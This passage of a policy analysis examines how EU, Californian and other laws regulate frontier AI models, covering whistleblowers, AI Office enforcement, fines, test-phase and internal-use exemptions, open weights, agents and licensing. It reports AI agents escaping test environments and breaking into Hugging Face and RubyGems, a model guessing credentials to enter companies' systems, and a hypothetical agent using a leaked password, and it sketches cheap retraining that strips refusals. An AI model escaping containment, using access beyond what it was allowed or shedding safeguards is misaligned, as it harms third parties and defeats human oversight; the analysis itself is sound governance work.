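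So for two of the clearest warnings so far, the state law in force probably imposed no duty, and whether European law did depends on a disputed point of law. The public knows about the break-ins largely because the companies published accounts of them, and it cannot know how many similar cases companies chose not to publish.

The White House has since tried to fill the gap without a law. In October, the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Hardly any of the definitions in the table would cover that incident, since it involved no obvious injury, theft or attack.

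The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, is to build an early-warning system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A broad instruction like the task force's warning covers unusual events that a careful definition misses, but it also leaves companies to guess what counts as rogue behaviour and when a report is late.

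### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people who can reveal that a developer has concealed an incident or weakened a test. Suppose a biologist on the Californian developer's testing team believes that the study's 20-point uplift is an underestimate, because the version of the model tested still refused some requests. Her manager disagrees, and the developer sends the AI Office a model report that omits her objection.

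SB 53 protects her because her job is to assess catastrophic risks. She may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell employees in roles like hers about their rights. A software engineer on another team who noticed the same flaw would be protected only by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations but not of dangers that break no law.

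A weak study may break no rule if the developer's framework is vague, yet the June draft of the Great American AI Act would protect only employees who report violations of federal AI law. The draft also omits the duties, found in California and Illinois law, to tell staff their rights and provide an anonymous reporting channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

EU law takes a similar approach to the June draft. Its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. The Code's safety chapter goes beyond breaches of the law and mentions not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, reasonably believing it to be true. But it lists this only as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and clear messages from management, so a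 company could claim to have one on other grounds.

The experts who led the drafting thought the existing protections were too limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, which opened one in November 2025. The biologist in California could use it. But if her employer then dismissed her, she would probably have to seek a remedy under American law, as would most people who build frontier models, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries.

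Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only six people knew how the testers had configured the model, the source of a report about it must be one of them. Employees may also have a lot of money at stake in company shares. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's employment agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators. The new laws are partly a response to these worries.

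These channels are confidential, so a report could lead to a correction without anyone outside knowing. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, which should give the first indication of how often employees use the law.

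## How the rules are enforced

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could do little more than ask providers to cooperate. On 2 August 2026 it gained powers to demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. In the United States, enforcement falls to state attorneys general, who can seek only much smaller penalties.

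### From a suspicion to a formal request

The AI Office could learn of a problem through its whistleblower channel, for example if the Californian biologist reported that the model's refusals distorted her employer's uplift study. It could also learn of one from an incident report or from a firm like the one in Lyon. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a separate complaint channel for companies that build on someone else's model.

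The AI Office would probably start by talking to the developer. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a "first tool of choice". The developer could explain how it set up the study, or agree to repeat part of it. For an honest mistake, this is by far the fastest solution. But outsiders may never hear of the conversation, and a company can be vague without risking a fine.

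If talks with the provider fail, the Commission can send a formal request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask for the documents the provider already had to write, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. In this case, it could ask which version the testers used and whether any staff objected.

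The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also start the process. It can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, or send a "qualified alert" about a model that it thinks poses a systemic risk. An alert gives the AI Office a reason to investigate but does not oblige it to. According to the European Commission, most members work in universities and serve in a personal capacity for 24 months at a time.

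### Testing the model

The AI Office can then test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do this to check compliance when the provider's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in which case it doesn't have to request information first.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out how the European Commission can test a model. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. With this access, testers could remove the model's refusals and see how much help it gives without them. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, so that the provider cannot obstruct the tests by slowing them down, and make the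 provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers asked.

The Commission may hire outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is sensible, but the groups that know frontier models best, such as METR and Apollo Research, gained most of that knowledge by working with the developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude such groups, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise. The provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

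### Commitments, orders and recalls

Suppose the tests show an uplift of 30 points, above the developer's own 25-point tier. The developer can offer to add filters and limit the riskiest functions to vetted laboratories. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can make such commitments binding and declare the matter closed. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it closed.

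If the provider makes no acceptable offer, the Commission can request measures. It can tell a provider to comply with the documentation and copyright rules, but it can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office therefore has to test a frontier model, or find somebody who can, before it can insist on a particular safeguard, such as a filter.

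The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The Act expressly requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate, not that it follow an evaluation, although a court would surely expect strong evidence. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can comply within hours by cutting off European customers. If the model is open-weight, the developer can stop distributing it but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

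Regulators may also restrict a model too late for it to matter. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers can say they have fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Pandit wants regulators to specify in advance which measures they might require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes the safety problem.

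In emergencies, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it has opened a case. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The Commission could then keep a model off the market while it investigates. But the Act's articles on these powers do not mention interim measures, and the Act authorises the Commission only to write detailed procedures. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission would probably reply that it could already request a restriction and has only set out how to do so quickly.

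### The provider's rights

To impose a fine, the Commission must open formal proceedings and send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, and the reply can be no longer than 50 pages (about 35,000 words). Supporting evidence can go in annexes. The Commission can extend the deadline if the provider asks in time and gives good reasons.

At this stage the provider also receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can normally read the whole file unredacted, but may not tell their client what is in it. In the biologist's case, the file might include her report, which could reveal who she is. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

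The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court proceedings. The provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### How large the fines can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Californian developer had a turnover of €40 billion, the calculation would be:

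0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The law firm Freshfields interprets turnover as the whole corporate group's, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company could face a very large fine.

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The amount must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice.

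The same maximum applies to a provider that refuses information, gives misleading answers, denies access to its model or ignores a requested measure. Christoph (2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for withholding information or access (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*), but Article 101 has no lower maximum. The mistake probably comes from Article 99, which sets a maximum of that size for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems (table in Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*).

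With a 1 percent tier, the developer in the example would risk at most €400 million by refusing to answer, but up to €1.2 billion if its answer revealed a serious breach, so a company with something to hide might well refuse. Under the actual text, refusing would not lower the maximum fine.

The rules are weaker against a provider that still defies them after being fined. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, but gives no rate for them. A provider that ignored a recall would therefore face a large fine, but perhaps no daily charge to pressure it into complying.

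Penalties elsewhere are far lower:

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
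| Korea's AI Basic Act | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

For a company with €40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine equals about eleven days of revenue, while California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals less than fifteen minutes. California's Attorney General would have to prove more than a thousand violations to reach the European maximum. A company that broke its safety framework to release a model a month early could pay the Californian penalty and still make much more money than if it had waited. SB 53 therefore has to rely mainly on companies' fear of bad publicity and of the harm a proven violation would do them in other lawsuits.

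No public record shows a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed in November 2026, is still undecided. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

### The record so far

On 31 July, before the Commission's new powers took effect, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The first formal requests followed in late August.

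Soares writes that in September the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The missing report is the clearest breach the Commission has confirmed so far. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI might argue that it cannot be fined for an earlier omission, but if the report was still missing on that date, the breach continued after the power began.

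The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. Virkkunen said in her opening remarks that the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered, among other things, whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the remarks and reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

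Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission had wanted to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Act's exemption for research could complicate both cases.

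The Commission has moved from dialogue to formal requests and may soon open proceedings. It has not announced any fines, binding commitments or restrictions on a model.

### How fast a case might move

The best guide to the speed of enforcement is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms that the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. The first fine under the DSA was against X, formerly Twitter.

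| Stage | DSA, case against X | AI Act, possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission can enforce | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First request to the company about the matter | October 2023 | By October 2026 |
| Formal proceedings | December 2023 | Possibly December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Preliminary findings | July 2024 | |
| Fine | December 2025 (€120 million) | |

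The early stages have taken almost the same time. If the rest did too, a fine for the summer's break-ins would arrive around the end of 2028. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced the models involved several times. The fine could still discourage other companies, but it would do nothing about the models that caused the problem.

Commitments can work much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened a DSA case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and its promise to withdraw them from the EU became binding 105 days after the case opened. This is the better precedent if the AI Office wants to change how a developer contains its agents while they are still in use. But TikTok only had to switch off one feature, whereas a developer that promises to keep its next model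 inside a test environment may not know how to do it.

The AI Act has only one kind of request for information, and a provider that ignores it can be fined. This gives the AI Office a procedural advantage over enforcement under the Digital Services Act (DSA), where a simple request does not compel an answer. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context* reports that Bing left a simple request from March 2024 unanswered, and the Commission had to follow it with a binding demand in May.

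But Christoph points out that the DSA team had more staff and long experience of competition cases. Fining X, an American company, also had political consequences. Less than three weeks later, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the country. This supports Leicht's view that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile, although the Commission did impose the fine.

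### Whether the AI Office has enough people

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Some of the other staff promote AI rather than regulate it, so the count of enforcement staff is more useful. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the safety of advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to those units during 2027.

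That would make about 111 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. The two units would be about 50 short of that even if all their staff worked on models, which some will not. If the Centre for the Governance of AI's projections are right, the EU's upper tier will contain roughly one to three models for each member of staff by the end of 2028.

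The comparison slightly overstates the problem, because a developer's models are similar in many ways and the AI Office can concentrate on the newest. It can also borrow experts from the Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency. But the hardest tasks, such as testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, need specialists who can work on one case for weeks. Two cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could occupy much of the safety unit. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources, expertise and political backing.

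The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. If the Californian developer launched its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model, while national authorities would supervise the Lyon firm's tool. Having one regulator for both makes sense, because a biased ranking can come from either the tool or the model. But it means more work for the AI Office, which must now supervise some of the world's most popular chatbots, including their compliance with the new rules on telling people that they are talking to a machine.

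The same amendment postponed the main duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to 2 December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, so the AI Office has about a year to fill its new posts before the high-risk rules begin to require the same staff.

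## Models and activities the present duties miss

The main legal question in the Commission's possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic is whether the AI Act's duties applied when the companies' agents broke out during tests. More staff would not settle that question. Most of the duties begin only when a provider places a model on the EU market, which means first making it available there in the course of business. The Act also does little about weights that people have already downloaded, or about agents that one company builds on another's model.

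### Models still in testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a provider releases a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. A model still in testing may therefore not legally count as a general-purpose model, in which case its developer has no duty to assess its risks or report what it does.

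The exemption lets universities and companies experiment without paperwork. This was reasonable when a model under test could do little more than answer its testers, but an agent under test can act on other people's computers. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines those as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a description that fits an accidental escape poorly.

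Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public in October. Barry Scannell, a partner at law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the AI Office will not enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

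The comparison weakens the Commission's position, because safety rules for laboratories apply before a virus gets out. If the Act applied only once the agents escaped, OpenAI had no earlier duty under it to build a stronger test environment, and the Commission could fault only what OpenAI did afterwards.

Article 55 offers a better argument. It covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would add little if the duty started at release. The duty to notify the European Commission can also start before training ends. The Commission's guidelines date a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and require continuous risk assessment from then on. The Code lets signatories go on developing a model only while its risks are acceptable. On this reading, the break-ins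 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans described the break-ins that way.

This reading works best for a model that its developer eventually releases. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from one pre-training run is the same model, so a test version may be part of a model already on sale. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If that model shares a pre-training run with a product on sale in Europe, the Commission has a strong case. If it came from a separate run and OpenAI never releases it, the Commission must also overcome the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

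Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A law that depends on details such as what the developer later decides to sell gives developers little guidance while a test is running, and that decision doesn't change how dangerous an escape is.

### Models that never leave the company

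Developers often use their newest models themselves long before customers can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the evaluation group Apollo Research. One important use is helping to design and train the next model. A model with a hidden flaw could pass that flaw on to the next one before anyone outside the company had examined the flawed model.

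According to Pistillo, many AI researchers believe that developers' most capable models are often the ones they use internally. If the Act does not cover those models, developers may owe the fewest duties for the most dangerous ones, and strict rules on release give them another reason to keep those models internal. OpenAI's internal research model played a part in the Hugging Face break-in, so keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

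The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, concludes that the Act generally does not apply to models that meet these conditions. A model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. The developer could reply that its engineers would have written the same code, only more slowly.

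Pistillo finds other ways to bring internal models under the Act. An internal model usually works inside a system with tools and permissions, and the Act covers a provider that puts such a system into service for its own use in the EU. The preamble then treats the model inside it as placed on the market. So if the Californian developer gave its Paris office an internal coding agent, the Act could apply to the underlying model. Pistillo would exempt only models built solely for scientific research and tests before internal use. But Pistillo treats the question as open, and the developer could avoid this argument by denying its Paris staff access.

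California's SB 53 mentions internal use explicitly.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test version of a model due for release | The Commission applies the safety duties from the start of pre-training; critics say they begin at release | The developer's safety framework applies; a public report is due at release |
| Model that only staff use | Disputed | Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and normally send the state a summary every three months |
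| If the risk assessment is weak | The AI Office can demand information, test the model and request safeguards | The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework |

Illinois goes slightly further and names development itself as a trigger, but the main disclosure duties in both states still start when a developer deploys a model, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about which models it covers, but it gives the state much less power over them.

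The EU could close the gap by attaching the duties to the company. Any provider with a general-purpose model on the EU market would have to assess risks, secure its weights and report incidents for every model it trains above 10^25 FLOP, from the start of pre-training, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Smaller models would keep the research exemption. Exempting isolated tests as well would be a mistake, since OpenAI had also meant to confine the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The duties would cover a Californian laboratory that sells in Europe, but a company that sells nothing there would not be covered.

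### Open-weight models

The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing documentation for authorities and downstream companies. To qualify, a provider must let anyone use, change and share the model, charge nothing for it, and publish its weights and basic information about its architecture and use. Models licensed only for research do not qualify, nor do models with systemic risk.

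Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, justifies lighter duties for developers that publish their models' weights by arguing that they can no longer supervise how the models are used, so responsibility shifts to whoever builds on them. That makes sense for paperwork about an ordinary model. But when a model has dangerous capabilities, a developer that cannot correct a mistake after release needs to be more careful beforehand. The Act is therefore right to exclude systemic-risk models from the exemption, although some dangerous models fall below the compute threshold.

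Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model publishes its weights, and researchers then discover that it can help with a biological weapon. The file is 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and common compression methods reduce it to about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The Commission orders a recall, the developer deletes the file and the main hosting sites remove their copies. But nobody has a complete list of the people who downloaded it, and some will have shared it under other names. The recall therefore stops law-abiding companies from using the model but doesn't stop anyone who has a copy and is planning an attack.

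Removing the safeguards also takes little compute. Retraining this model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about one 500,000th of the compute at which a modifier normally becomes a provider. Someone who removes the refusals and republishes the model therefore has no duties as a provider, unless the Commission departs from its indicative threshold. The original developer should have accounted for such tampering in its risk assessment. If it didn't, the Commission can fine it, but the altered model stays in circulation.

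Enforcement is harder still when the developer is abroad. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it places a model on the market, though most open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this too. The representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but a developer with no European sales or assets can ignore a fine. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. If the Lyon firm built such a model into a product anyway and sold it in Europe, the firm would count as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, even though it knows almost nothing about how the model was trained.

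The case for open release is strong for most models. With open weights, the Lyon firm could itself correct a bias in its hiring tool, and the developer could not change the model without warning. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study open models without asking the developer's permission, and small open projects have published some of the best training summaries.

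Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* that in July 2026 more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that restricting open-weight models would concentrate AI capability in too few hands. Nvidia has an interest here because it sells chips to the people who run these models, but the concern is fair, since letting three or four companies decide who may use advanced AI has its own dangers.

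These benefits don't require every model to be open. A narrow clause could let a provider publish the weights of a systemic-risk model only if the risk would be acceptable with every safeguard removed. The Code already moves signatories toward this standard by requiring safeguards that withstand attempts to retrain the model. A binding rule would also cover non-signatories such as Meta.

One objection is that withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already public. The clause could allow for that comparison, but developers could then use one careless release to justify the next. No European clause would stop a foreign developer that ignored it, so governments also need defences that work whichever model an attacker has, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

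### Agents built on another company's model

The AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent runs on another company's model, the rules for models and the rules for systems can apply to different companies.

Suppose the Lyon firm sells an ordering agent built on the Californian model, and the supermarket chain tells the agent to cut the cost of its milk. The agent searches the chain's mailbox, finds a password that a dairy once sent by mistake, logs into the dairy's system and lowers its prices. The dairy loses €80,000 before anyone notices. Such behaviour is plausible. According to Soares, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test, partly by guessing credentials it believed were within the test's scope.

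| Company | What it controls | Main duties under the AI Act | What it could say in its defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Californian developer | Training and built-in refusals | Assess large-scale risks; explain the model's abilities and limits to the Lyon firm | One dairy's loss is not a systemic risk, and it did not know the agent could read a mailbox |
| Lyon firm | The agent's instructions, tools and permissions | Make clear to people who deal with the agent that it is an AI | Ordering milk is not a high-risk use, and its own tests found no problem |
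| Supermarket chain | The goal and access to the mailbox | Almost none for this use | It gave a lawful instruction and followed the manual |

All three companies contributed to the loss, and all three could plausibly have met their duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The Act's main requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes a hiring tool that only ranks applicants, because of its purpose, but not an ordering agent that can log into other companies' computers.

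If the agent recruited staff instead, more duties would apply once the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The Lyon firm would have to manage risks and design the agent so that people could oversee it. Teichmann explains that the supermarket chain would have to monitor the agent's performance and keep its logs for at least six months. But an agent that remembers past tasks can gradually change its behaviour. Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies a system can become its provider, and it is unclear how this applies to a change that nobody decided to make. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how they change.

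Part of the difficulty is that a company using an agent may not know the agent's risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep information confidential, they may not know that they have created a risk, and the risk may appear only when several components work together. In the milk example, a persistent model, an open mailbox and an order to save money were each fairly harmless alone.

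Testing by the developer does not solve this. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

Researchers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Nannini and colleagues think that the Act already covers agents in principle, that other EU laws add duties depending on what an agent does, and that companies mainly lack guidance. The AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect rules written for separate models and systems to miss risks that arise when people use agents. They seem to be right about the ordering agent, because guidance can explain existing duties but cannot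 add stock ordering to the high-risk list.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In regulated industries, the company using the AI would remain primarily responsible. This approach is fair in principle, but somebody would have to establish what each company knew, and a company that had avoided finding out might be held less responsible.

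Giving one company the duty in advance would be simpler. The law could require whoever sells an agent that can act on outside systems, whatever the agent is for, to restrict its permissions, record each action with the model version and instruction behind it, and provide a way to stop it. In the example this would be the Lyon firm, which chose the agent's tools. The developer would have to answer the firm's questions within a fixed time after an incident. The records would show what happened, though liability law would decide whether the dairy gets its money back.

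### Military and national-security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Korea's law has a similar exclusion, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

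The word "exclusively" limits the European exclusion. If the Californian developer sells the same model to supermarkets and to a defence ministry, it still owes its duties for the model, but the Act does not govern the ministry's targeting system. A version trained only for the ministry is a harder case, because the exclusion mentions systems rather than models, and under the Commission's guidelines a version from the same pre-training run is still the same model. The AI Office would have little chance of testing that version.

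Some exclusion for military uses is unavoidable, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and no government would let the Commission recall its weapons. But a fault that comes from training can appear in both the military and civilian versions of a model. If an agent in a military system ignores a command to stop, the version in a hospital may do the same. A narrower exclusion could require the developer to report a fault to security-cleared staff at the AI Office when it also affects the civilian model, without revealing the military operation. Even then, a ministry might classify the fault itself, and the developer would need its permission to warn the hospital.

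## Requiring approval before release

None of the laws described so far requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the Californian developer sends the AI Office its model report by the day of release and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A licensing law would give that decision to a government. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced such a bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Even without a licensing law, the Trump administration has intervened since June in who may use some new models.

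### How a licence works

Suppose the developer needed an American licence for its new model, the one that gives partial help with a biological weapon. The developer would first submit an application describing the model, its intended customers and its safeguards, with evidence such as test results, outside evaluators' reports and an account of how it protects the weights.

The agency, or a body it has licensed, then runs its own tests. It might repeat the uplift study with 400 biology graduates instead of 40 to check far more reliably whether the 20-point difference was real. The agency compares the result with a published standard and decides whether and how the model may be released. If the limit were 25 points, it might let the developer sell access to the model but forbid it to publish the weights or to offer advanced biology functions to anyone except vetted laboratories.

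The agency also needs the power to suspend or revoke a licence, because some dangers appear only after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Like a European recall, revocation would come too late for a model whose weights are public.

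Developers update their models often, so the law must also define which changes need a new application. If every change needed one, the agency would get more applications than it could handle. But a loose rule lets a new product pass as a small change to an old one. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a variant of a design from the 1960s, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

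Requiring a licence only for release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. To cover such cases, a law would have to require approval before internal use or before training.

### How a power to block differs

A licence requires the developer to wait until the agency approves a model before releasing it, while a power to block lets the developer release the model unless the agency forbids it. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is of the second type.

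The choice between requiring a licence and giving an agency the power to block a release matters most when the agency is short of time or staff. A licence requirement then delays safe models, while under a power to block, dangerous models can be released before the agency acts. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that its model is acceptable. An agency that wants to block a model must usually show that it is unacceptable, often with evidence that only the developer has.

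American drug law has tried both letting the regulator block a release and requiring its approval first. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application inadequate, which kept the drug off the market until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States. The power to block worked only because one reviewer persisted. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval.

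### Earlier proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could take licences away. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a released model is hard to keep safe, and that its abilities can spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what companies were developing, and enforcement that might include licences. CSIS describes how the political mood then turned against regulation.

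Members of Congress continued to propose requiring approval before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). One of the bill's stated purposes was to give Congress test data for later rules. By September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

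### What the Trump administration does now

In May 2026 the White House was studying an order that would let it block unsafe models. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI favoured the idea, while Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reservations. The White House postponed a draft order late that month, and President Trump signed a nearly identical one on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

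The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The benchmark doesn't measure help with biological weapons, so a model that excelled only at that would not be covered. The section of the order that sets up this process states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing.

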